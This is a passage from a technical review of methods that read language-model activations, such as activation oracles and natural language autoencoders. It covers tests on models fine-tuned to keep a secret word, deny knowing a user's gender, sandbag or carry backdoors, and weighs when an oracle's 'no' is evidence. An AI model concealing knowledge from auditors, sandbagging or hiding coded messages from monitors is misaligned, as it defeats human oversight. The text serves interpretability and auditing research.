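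Both inferences need a baseline for guessing, which the paper does not report for these experiments. A verbalizer that has learned the ten fantasy sports and picks one at random will be right 10% of the time, and one that favours the more common sports may do better. So a verbalizer should be expected to score zero only if it declines to answer, and LIT's scores of 0.12 to 0.28 could be mostly guesswork. Its score of 0.45 on foods is harder to explain by guessing. The verbalizer may have recalled what it had learned about those people, or one food may have been very common.

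Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for Patchscopes because it gets 32 attempts. If each attempt picked independently at random from ten values, at least one would be right about 97% of the time. Real attempts vary less than that, but luck could still explain Patchscopes' much lower scores.

Even so, the verbalizer is not a reliable source on what the source model knows. It named fantasy foods and sports when the source model had no information about them, and a user would have had no way to tell. It is unclear whether the verbalizer was recalling facts about a particular person or picking from a list.

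In the first experiment, the fantasy attributes are arbitrary, so learning about 160 people can't tell the verbalizer which sport one of the other 40 prefers. It can only teach the vocabulary, for instance that Zephyrball is a sport. LIT may therefore have risen from zero to an average of 24% because it could now name the possible answers, and the original zeros may have occurred because it couldn't. To score on the fantasy version, the verbalizer had to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen and that was not in the source model's prompt. If it had read "a fast ball game" from the activations, it would still have scored zero.

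### Whether the fact was in the activation

A verbalizer can't report a fact that the activation doesn't contain. The probe was supposed to test whether the activations contained the facts, but it averaged only 25%, about the same as LIT. If the ten values were evenly spread, the probe would have had only about 16 training examples for each, with 4,096 numbers per activation. Li and colleagues argue that what the probe did learn probably came from the activations. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether the activations also contained the facts the probe failed to learn.

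The source model's own recall was 78% to 97% for five of the attributes, so those facts were in its weights. For countries it was only 20%, so a reader of the activations had little to find. But even the facts in the weights were not necessarily in the activations that the verbalizer read. Nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the source model to retrieve a favourite board game, and it might do so only after later words make one relevant. A verbalizer reading the activations of the name would then fail because the fact was not yet recoverable from them, even if the source model would use it a few words later.

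Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this matters. They reversed the question by giving the source model a person's shuffled attributes, followed by "Their name is", and asking the verbalizer for the name. The source model had learned the shuffled facts, while the verbalizer had learned only the unshuffled ones. The verbalizer got part of the name right 3% of the time from layer 20 and 14% of the time from layers 30 and 31, the last two tested. In earlier trials without "Their name is", the score was zero.

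They attribute the increase to the source model being about to output the first name. They also inserted each activation into the same layer of a closely related model, so the verbalizer was partly just finishing the source model's computation. The verbalizer never produced a full name unless it had also learned the shuffled facts. Still, a piece of planted knowledge became partly readable at the point where the source model needed it. The main PersonaQA test instead covers facts that the source model does not yet need, and it averages over layers 1 to 15 of 32.

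The accuracy of a description also depends on which verbalizer produces it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, gave several verbalizers the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked questions about the input text. With each method at its best layer, Patchscopes scored 0.03, a LatentQA-trained verbalizer 0.48 and their own method 0.61. Missing information therefore can't explain all of the other methods' low scores.

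Zhao and colleagues separate reading from answering, as the inversion test does, so that a person can inspect the reconstructed text between the two steps. This would not help with PersonaQA, because the training rewards reconstructions that preserve the content of the input text, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" does not mention France or skiing.

PersonaQA provides good evidence that LIT and Patchscopes fail to report planted facts from a name's activations and give other answers instead. It is weaker evidence that verbalizers can't report what only the source model has learned. Testing that claim requires a better-trained verbalizer, or a planted fact that the source model is likely to represent while it processes the prompt.

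### The activation oracle recipe

Karvonen and colleagues tried both in December 2025, in response to an earlier version of Li and colleagues' study. Their activation oracles receive a prompt that gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training data has three parts:

- 64,000 LatentQA examples, which ask about the instructions that a model has received.
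- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. They cover properties such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable or what tense a sentence is in.
- 600,000 context-prediction examples, the practice at recovering nearby words that later raised worries about text inversion.

Context prediction needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from any text. The words to predict never overlap with the words whose activations the oracle receives, so it can't simply copy them. For the classification questions, Karvonen and colleagues mostly supply a single activation, because an oracle given the whole sequence could answer many of the questions by text inversion.

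The activations come from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the source model. They are added to the placeholder's vector after the oracle's second layer. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting that vector instead, its length grew 100,000-fold during training. They built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, using a somewhat different recipe for Claude. Training the Qwen oracle took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

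Every oracle was trained on activations from the original model, as publicly released or deployed, and tested on activations from a fine-tuned copy that was not used in its training. The oracle therefore could not have learned the planted facts itself, and it had no training on models altered in this way.

### PersonaQA again

Li and colleagues' dataset was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own with guidance from the original's creators. They used only the shuffled version, because its answers are real words already in the oracle's vocabulary. Their dataset has 100 people and 50,000 biographies and interviews. The source model again processes "My name is" and a name, and the oracle answers questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

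For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training mixture. The Claude oracle reached 35%, though its score did not clearly depend on which training data it received. The improvement on the open models is small, and the untrained verbalizer is not an ideal baseline because training also teaches an oracle to give short, direct answers, which could raise the number of lucky guesses. A cleaner control would give the trained oracle activations from the original model for the same names and measure how often its answers matched the planted facts by chance.

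Karvonen and colleagues could not train a probe to estimate how much information was recoverable from the activations, because many attributes had only three to five examples. They found that the planted knowledge was fragile. The fine-tuned source models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50%. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on those yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models whose activations they read. This suggests that some of the information was recoverable from the activations even though the source model did not use it to answer those questions.

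### Secrets that differ while the text stays the same

The strongest evidence that oracles can read planted knowledge comes from a different test, Taboo. It uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from hints. Karvonen and colleagues ran each copy on prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word.

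The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the earlier methods that look inside the model. The score is low, but neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge can explain it. All 20 models process the same prompts, so a verbalizer that relied on the text or on its own knowledge would give the same distribution of answers for each. If it names the secret word $w$ with probability $p_w$, its average accuracy over the 20 models is

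$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{w} p_w \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%,$$

because the probabilities of 20 different words can't add up to more than 1 when the verbalizer names one word at a time. An accuracy well above 5% means that the answers depend on differences between the models' activations.

In another test, the source model had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that it knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time when given the activations of the whole prompt. A third task gave the source model a hidden instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The oracle scored 59%, and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%. This task is weaker evidence for planted knowledge than Taboo because the encoded instruction is in the prompt, so a verbalizer could also succeed by recovering the text and decoding it.

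Karvonen and colleagues also tested six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to infer what the fine-tuning was about. It scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject area, and matched an existing method designed for such differences. In some runs the agent could also question both models directly, so the score does not measure the oracle's contribution alone.

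A verbalizer from a natural language autoencoder passes a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compared three Taboo models on identical text, each fine-tuned from the same base model and with its own secret word. A verbalizer trained only on the base model named each model's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions.

These successes don't contradict the failures on PersonaQA. A Taboo model has one secret that matters to nearly every reply, whereas a PersonaQA model has hundreds of facts, and the activations of a person's name may contain few of them. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by making 90% of the Taboo and gender training data ordinary conversation, but they acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in more complicated ways than their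 experiments do.

An oracle that finds the secret word in a fifth of cases gives a wrong answer in most of the others, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer and colleagues partly remedied this by sampling ten answers for each case and keeping only the cases in which at least eight agreed. On their version of Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and the answer was right in 94.3% of those.

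## Information in the activation that the decoder fails to report

An oracle may fail to name a Taboo model's secret word because the activation doesn't contain it. If the word can be recovered from the activation, the failure is an *omission*. A *confabulation* is a claim in the description that the source text contradicts or does not support. A person can look for confabulations by checking each claim against the text. An omission leaves no claim to check, so finding one requires another method that can recover the missing information from the same activation.

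Omissions and false statements often occur together. If an oracle answers "tree" for a model whose secret word is "leaf", it has left out the right word and supplied a wrong one. An oracle can also omit information by being vague. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4% of the responses were too generic to count as right or wrong.

### Words that appear only in a multiple-choice test

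Some omissions depend on how the oracle has to answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave four oracles activations from Taboo models with 20 different secret words. They let each oracle answer freely, then computed the probability it assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer. Each figure below comes from 6,000 samples.

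| Model behind the oracle | Correct in free text | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

As in Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo test, an oracle that ignored the activations could average no more than 5%. The additional correct answers under forced choice must therefore come from information in the activations that the oracle left out of its free-text answers. Almost every wrong free-text answer contained none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and in a third to a half of these cases it picked the right word under forced choice.

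Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gap to competition between possible answers. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, and a generic word like "secret" fits the question well enough to take a large share. Forced choice removes the generic words, but it requires a list that includes the right answer, which someone auditing a model for an unknown secret won't have.

### Oracles that miss the word they trained on

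Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle can also acquire a blind spot for one particular word. They distinguish between a concept being present in an activation and being *verbalizable*, meaning that the oracle can put it into the right words when asked. In both cases the concept can be recovered from the activation, but by different readers.

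The source models are 20 copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to play Taboo, four for each of the secret words leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Cooperative copies give hints without saying the word, and strict copies also learn to refuse attempts to extract it. Some copies were trained only on Taboo data, and others on an equal mixture of Taboo data and ordinary conversation.

Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, using the same questions and answers each time and changing only the model that supplied the activations. They trained a *base oracle* on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, and the others on activations from Taboo models. An oracle trained on a leaf model's activations was especially bad at finding "leaf", though one might expect the opposite. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word when a cooperative model, trained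 only on Taboo data, was giving a hint.

| Secret word | Base oracle | Oracles trained on models with other words | Oracle trained on a model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 94% | 78% | 45% |
| Flag | 96% | 83% | 47% |
| Leaf | 90% | 49% | 14% |
| Moon | 94% | 82% | 46% |
| Wave | 95% | 61% | 22% |

The averages are 94%, 71% and 35%. A figure caption in the paper describes them as covering all the test conditions, but they match the detailed results only for the hints condition. In the other three conditions, the prompt demanded the word, told the model to think about it silently, or asked for a hint and supplied a fixed neutral reply. Averaging over all four conditions gives about 80%, 44% and 18%.

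Part of the loss occurs even when the oracle is trained on a Taboo model with a different word. On hints, this training lowered the score by 23 percentage points, and training on a model with the same word lowered it by another 36. This additional loss is between 33 and 39 points for every word. "Leaf" and "wave" have the lowest scores in the last column mainly because they were harder for all the Taboo-trained oracles.

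The blind spot was much smaller for the other source models. When half of a cooperative model's training data was ordinary conversation, oracles trained on other words recovered the secret from 73% of hints, and same-word oracles recovered it from 66%. For strict models trained only on Taboo data, the figures were 39% and 37%, and the same-word oracle for "wave" did slightly better than the others. The large effect is therefore specific to narrowly fine-tuned cooperative models. All the experiments used a single base model.

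A further experiment shows that the blind spot comes from the oracle, not the source model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret, then gave the same activations to several oracles. On hints, the base oracle gave "moon" an average probability of 0.32, the leaf oracle 0.24 and the moon oracle 0.14. For "leaf", the probabilities were 0.060, 0.011 and 0.069, respectively. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the moon oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf". "Leaf" was harder for every oracle to report, so the informative comparison is between oracles on the same word.

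### Whether the word was in the activation

The base oracle provides the most direct evidence that the words were recoverable, since it received the same activations and the same question as the other oracles. With hints, it may have relied on text inversion, because the hints describe the word. But when the source models replied with a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand", all five processed identical text, so an oracle relying on the text alone could average at most 20%. The base oracle named the word 68% of the time, compared with 4% for oracles trained on other words and under 1% for same-word oracles.

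Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for the secret words without an oracle. The *logit lens* applies a model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, which ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the activation points to each token. They applied it to the difference between the average activations of a Taboo model and those of the original model. For cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, four of the five secret words ranked in the top 25 of about 152,000 tokens when the model was giving hints. "Book" ranked around 1,000th, still far above the rank of about 78,000th expected by chance.

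This method has no training step, so it can't have learned the answers from labels, but it misses information that other decoders recover. With the fixed neutral reply, "book" ranked no better than chance, but the base oracle named it 98% of the time.

The logit lens results also suggest how the blind spot might arise. If nearly every activation in an oracle's training data carries a trace of "leaf", and the right answer never depends on it, the oracle may learn to ignore it. For this to happen, the trace would have to appear even in text unrelated to the game. Cooperative models trained only on Taboo data had the clearest traces of four of the five words when they answered unrelated questions, such as arithmetic problems, and their same-word oracles had the largest blind spots. "Book" doesn't fit this explanation, because it left no such trace but its oracle still had a large blind spot.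 Bersia and Gaintseva did not test the explanation directly.

### What a probe adds

A linear probe is a useful comparison because its output is limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "password" or leave the answer blank. It also has no language training that would make one word more natural than another. If a probe succeeds where an oracle fails, something in the activations distinguishes the cases. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, as in the PersonaQA experiments, where the probe had few training examples.

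Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word with over 98% accuracy in every condition, including arithmetic and other unrelated questions, on which the base oracle never named the word. But such accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity. A comparison with random labels tests for this.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be labelled a conjunction. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus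 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate at labelling parts of speech and 71.2% accurate at memorising random labels, a gap of 26.0 percentage points. For a more flexible probe with one hidden layer, the gap was $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$ points. The flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech in an accessible form.

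Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both sets of labels.

However, accuracy on a control task also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the test on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations identify individual words very well, even if they also encode grammar.

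The secret-word probes have a similar weakness. Bersia and Gaintseva trained and tested them on different activations from the same 20 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may leave a distinctive pattern in each model's activations, so a probe could learn to recognise each model and memorise its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this possibility but report no control task for it.

One could build a control task by assigning the five words to the 20 models at random and retraining the probe. If the probe scored 98% with the real words and 95% with the random ones, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) would be 3 points, and recognising individual models could explain nearly all of its success. If it scored 30% with the random words, its selectivity would be 68 points, and the models that share a secret word would need to have something in common that random groups of models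 lack.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on one group of models and tested them on others, for example training on cooperative models and testing on strict ones. They report strong transfer in the conditions that concern the secret, which memorising individual models can't explain. But models with the same word also shared many of their training conversations, so the probes may be detecting some other effect of those conversations.

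They also probed the oracles' own activations as the oracles answered. A late-layer probe identified the secret word behind a hint about 93% of the time for each Taboo-trained oracle and 94% of the time for the base oracle. These figures combine all five words, but even if every error were on the word an oracle was trained on, the probe would still have identified that word about 65% of the time.

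Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle still represents the secret word but doesn't output it. That may be right, but they averaged the oracle's activations over the tokens of its answer. If the oracle consistently writes "tree" when the secret is "leaf", the probe can identify the secret from the oracle's representation of "tree".

An intervention gives better evidence about where the omission arises. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only, and the probability of the omitted word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. So fine-tuning those layers had suppressed the word. The test used only 20 hints per word and did not include words that the oracle could already read, so it's unclear whether the intervention corrected this specific omission or improved the oracle more generally.

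None of these tests shows whether the source model uses the secret word. It probably does when it gives a hint, since it has to describe the word. But a trace of the word that a probe detects while the model solves an arithmetic problem may have no effect on the answer.

### Sensitivity to the wording of a question

What an oracle reports also depends on how a researcher asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned the verbalizer from their natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' data. They found that simple rewordings shifted evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction.

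One of their examples comes from a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could. They asked the oracle either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an explanation, so the oracle only has to agree. An oracle that omitted the ethical concern when asked the open question might report it when asked the second, but it might also agree without having found anything in the activation.

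Training can make an oracle ignore the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained other copies of Opus 4.6 to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, then gave them the same question-answering training. Most of these oracles worked about as well as those that started from the autoencoder. But on one test, the copies trained on two and three million passages tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question, so a low score on that test is little evidence of what the activation contained.

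An open description avoids suggesting an answer, but may leave out what the researcher wants to know because space is limited. A specific question directs the oracle to that information, but also makes it easier for the oracle to confabulate. For example, one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names on a sandbagging question about bypassing electronic locks.

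### What follows from a "no"

A "no" from an oracle shows that this oracle did not report the information when given these activations and this question. Whether it is also evidence that the information is absent depends on how often the oracle reports it when it is present. Let $h$ be that hit rate, and let $p$ be the probability, before asking, that the information is there. If the oracle never reports information that is absent, the probability that it is present despite a "no" is

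$$\frac{(1-h)\,p}{(1-h)\,p + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a cooperative model's secret word is a particular one of the five words, such as "leaf", and treats the oracle's failure to name it as evidence against it. That failure lowers the probability to about 6% with the base oracle, whose average hit rate on hints is 94%, but only to 39% with the same-word oracle, whose hit rate is 35%. With the fixed neutral reply, the same-word oracle almost never names the word, so its failure to do so leaves the probability at about 50%.

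The hit rate has to be measured on cases where the information is known to be present, under the same conditions as the decoder's actual use. For example, Torrielli and colleagues found that the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was 6% accurate with activations from the middle of the source model and 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through. The hit rate for yes-or-no questions has to be measured separately, because the Qwen oracles that Bauer and colleagues tested tended to answer "No" whatever the activation contained.

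An oracle's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the Gemma-2-9B oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, it wrote "100" almost every time, although most of its free-text answers were wrong. On hints from a leaf model, Bersia and Gaintseva's leaf oracle gave an average probability of 0.86 to its preferred answer but only 0.28 to "leaf".

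An oracle trained on a different model's activations can reveal a blind spot, as the base oracle did here. This check is harder if the trait emerged during the original training, because there may be no earlier version of the model without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that there is some information no verbalizer can put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Other interpretability methods can detect the trigger, but the model may be unable to describe it. Even if a verbalizer had a high hit rate on secret words, its answering "no" when asked about such a trigger would not be good evidence that the trigger is absent.

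## Descriptions trained to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't answer questions, so it avoids the problem of suggestive ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train it to write descriptions that a reconstructor can use to rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction succeeds, the description carries a lot of information about the activation, but any particular sentence in it may still be false.

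### The round trip

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the source model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt for four or five short snippets about a vector, with the activation $h$ replacing one token's embedding, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only $z$. It keeps the source model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$ of $h$.

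Every activation is first rescaled to length 1, so the reconstructor only has to recover a direction. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2\,\right].$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

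$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\,\right]}.$$

If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Two plain copies of the source model can't learn this from scratch, because the verbalizer at first writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut snippets of text off at random points and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write a short analysis of each, listing what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the last token's activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the analysis. Claude saw only the text, so its analyses are guesses about what the activation contains, but fine-tuning on them brings the FVE to between 0.3 and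 0.4.

Reinforcement learning does the rest, without any more analyses from Claude. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor makes a guess from each one, and the training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary supervised step towards the true activations. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the negative logarithm of the error and subtract a penalty:

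$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{AV} \,\|\, \text{AV}_{\text{init}}\right).$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and $\text{AV}_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far AV's word probabilities have moved from those of $\text{AV}_{\text{init}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this change. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

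### What the reward leaves open

The loss depends on the description only through $\hat{h}(z)$. Two descriptions that produce the same reconstruction get the same reward, even if one of them is false or gibberish. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the text readable but don't check its claims against the input.

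The verbalizer and reconstructor might settle on a code that carries information beyond what the words say, which is called steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. So the reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions say rather than their exact wording. This doesn't rule out a code made of false statements, because those can survive rewriting. For example, if a verbalizer named the same king for every text about a certain period, the French translation would name him too.

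The other worry is text inversion, where a verbalizer could earn a good reward by copying out the input. NLA descriptions do sometimes quote input sentences verbatim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that full inversion is impossible because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations used in training come from longer contexts. They suggest that, within this limit, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

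That argument covers only full inversion. A description can easily hold the most useful 100 words of a long context, or all of a short prompt. Li and colleagues' inverters recovered little exact wording from a single token's activation, which is a separate reason to doubt that copying plays a large part, although they worked with a different model and layer. But a verbalizer can still reconstruct the gist of the text within the length limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks they use to track an NLA's progress. On one of them, classification, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

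### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to find out which claims to believe. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description and judged them against the input. The researchers sorted the claims by specificity. For a passage on Korean history, for example, a claim could be about the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), a named entity (a figure called Jungjong) or a detail such as an alleged quotation.

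The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details, and even the false claims were mostly on topic. For example, the NLA described the Korean passage as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which the passage did not mention.

Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. A reader who has descriptions of several neighbouring tokens can use recurrence to help judge which claims are true, but mistakes can recur too, because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information.

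The third test deleted claims from the description and measured how much the reconstructor's error increased. Deleting a claim that reflects nothing in the activation should increase the error only slightly. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that were related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy on individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

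The result for related false claims means that the reward can favour them. "*Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" misidentifies the source the passage mentions, but it indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about Joseon history. If the verbalizer deleted it, the reconstructor would lose that hint unless another sentence supplied it.

All of these tests check claims about the input text. They can't check a claim that the source model suspects a trick or is planning a rhyme, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

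### Useful descriptions full of unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness, truth about the text and writing quality separately. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, serves as three judges, each given different information.

The utility judge receives only the description and a multiple-choice question. In 12 classification tasks, it must identify properties of the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it contains a certain name. It must also pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates and predict whether the source model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification. These tasks therefore test what can be recovered from the activation through the description.

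The source-support judge receives the description and the source text. It splits the description into assertions and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the text as evidence for the first two verdicts. It skips predictions about what comes next and claims about hidden computation. The writing judge receives only the description and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, repetition and internal contradictions.

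The table shows the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Source model | Classification accuracy | Correct continuation chosen | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in those assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
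| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An example from Lek and colleagues shows how both sets of numbers can be high. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description gives his full name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell, and his full name again as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, and they contradict one another. Yet a reader of the description would know that the text is about a person's real name, and could pick the right continuation from a list. Two of the three invented names end in "ell", as the real one does, so the activation probably carried the last piece of the name without the rest.

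Multiple-choice accuracy could come from such broad cues alone. Lek and colleagues therefore paired similar texts and wrote one question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, disagree about who lent the book. The judge answers the question once from the right description and once from the description of the other text, and the score is

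$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{right description})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{other description})}.$$

A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero. Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs with Anthropic's recipe, and the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Without a description, the judge is at chance (50%). The right description raised the probability of the correct answer to about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% late in training (geometric means, calculated from the reported gains). The descriptions therefore carry more detail about the particular text after reinforcement learning, but a reader who relies on them for such details will still often be wrong.

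The rate of 76% to 93% unsupported assertions measures only whether the descriptions are correct about the text, not how often they misreport the source model. A model can infer something that its input doesn't state, or get something wrong, and a description that accurately reported this would still count as unsupported. However, this can't plausibly explain a description that names both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell in the same sentence.

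### Flat or rising

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed "roughly flat" during training. They had some reason to hope it would fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They took the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. Lek and colleagues, however, found that confabulation increased as reconstructions improved.

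The study that found a flat rate used NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the one that found a rising rate used NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start analyses for the Claude NLAs, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote them for the reruns. The first study counted claims that were verifiably false about the context, whereas the second also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted.

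The size of the rise also depends on the measure. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between the FVE and a "confabulation index". The index averages two ratios, one for unsupported assertions and one for the number of writing defects. Judging from the changes and final scores they report, writing defects roughly doubled during training, while the share of unsupported assertions grew by about a sixth at most. The index therefore rises mainly because the writing gets worse, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declines. The correlations are also weak evidence of a causal link between the FVE and the index, because both rise over the same training run.

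That leaves a rise of up to 11 percentage points in unsupported content for three open models. The rise is probably real for those models. As Lek and colleagues point out, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides some support, having found that the plausibility of claims declined during training in NLAs with a normal warm start. No comparable measurement shows a rise for the Claude NLAs. Details of the training recipe may matter as much as the stage of training, since Anthropic's Qwen NLA has a rate of 92.6% and the rerun for the same model has a rate of 83.7%.

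Both studies imply that most of the confabulation is present before reinforcement learning starts. If the reruns ended at 78–84% after a rise of no more than 11 points, about two thirds or more of their assertions were already unsupported after the warm start. The warm start is a likely cause. In the published example, the Korean text breaks off partway through the word "Joseon", and Claude's analysis mentions arrests on 15 November 1519 and quotes two section headings from earlier in the passage. The verbalizer has to learn to write this from a single activation at the fragment "Jos". If the date can't be recovered from that activation, the verbalizer can at best learn that such descriptions contain dates and supply a likely one. Bauer and colleagues made the same complaint about training activation oracles on details that the activations don't contain.

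### Four directions with the same mean

Lek and colleagues also looked for a flaw in the objective itself. A description usually narrows down the possible activations without singling one out, but the reconstructor must output a single vector. Under squared error, the best vector depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description, so the objective doesn't reward information that leaves this average unchanged.

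Their example has four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. Suppose the true activation points right. Without a description, the reconstructor might as well guess "right". Its squared error is then 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of

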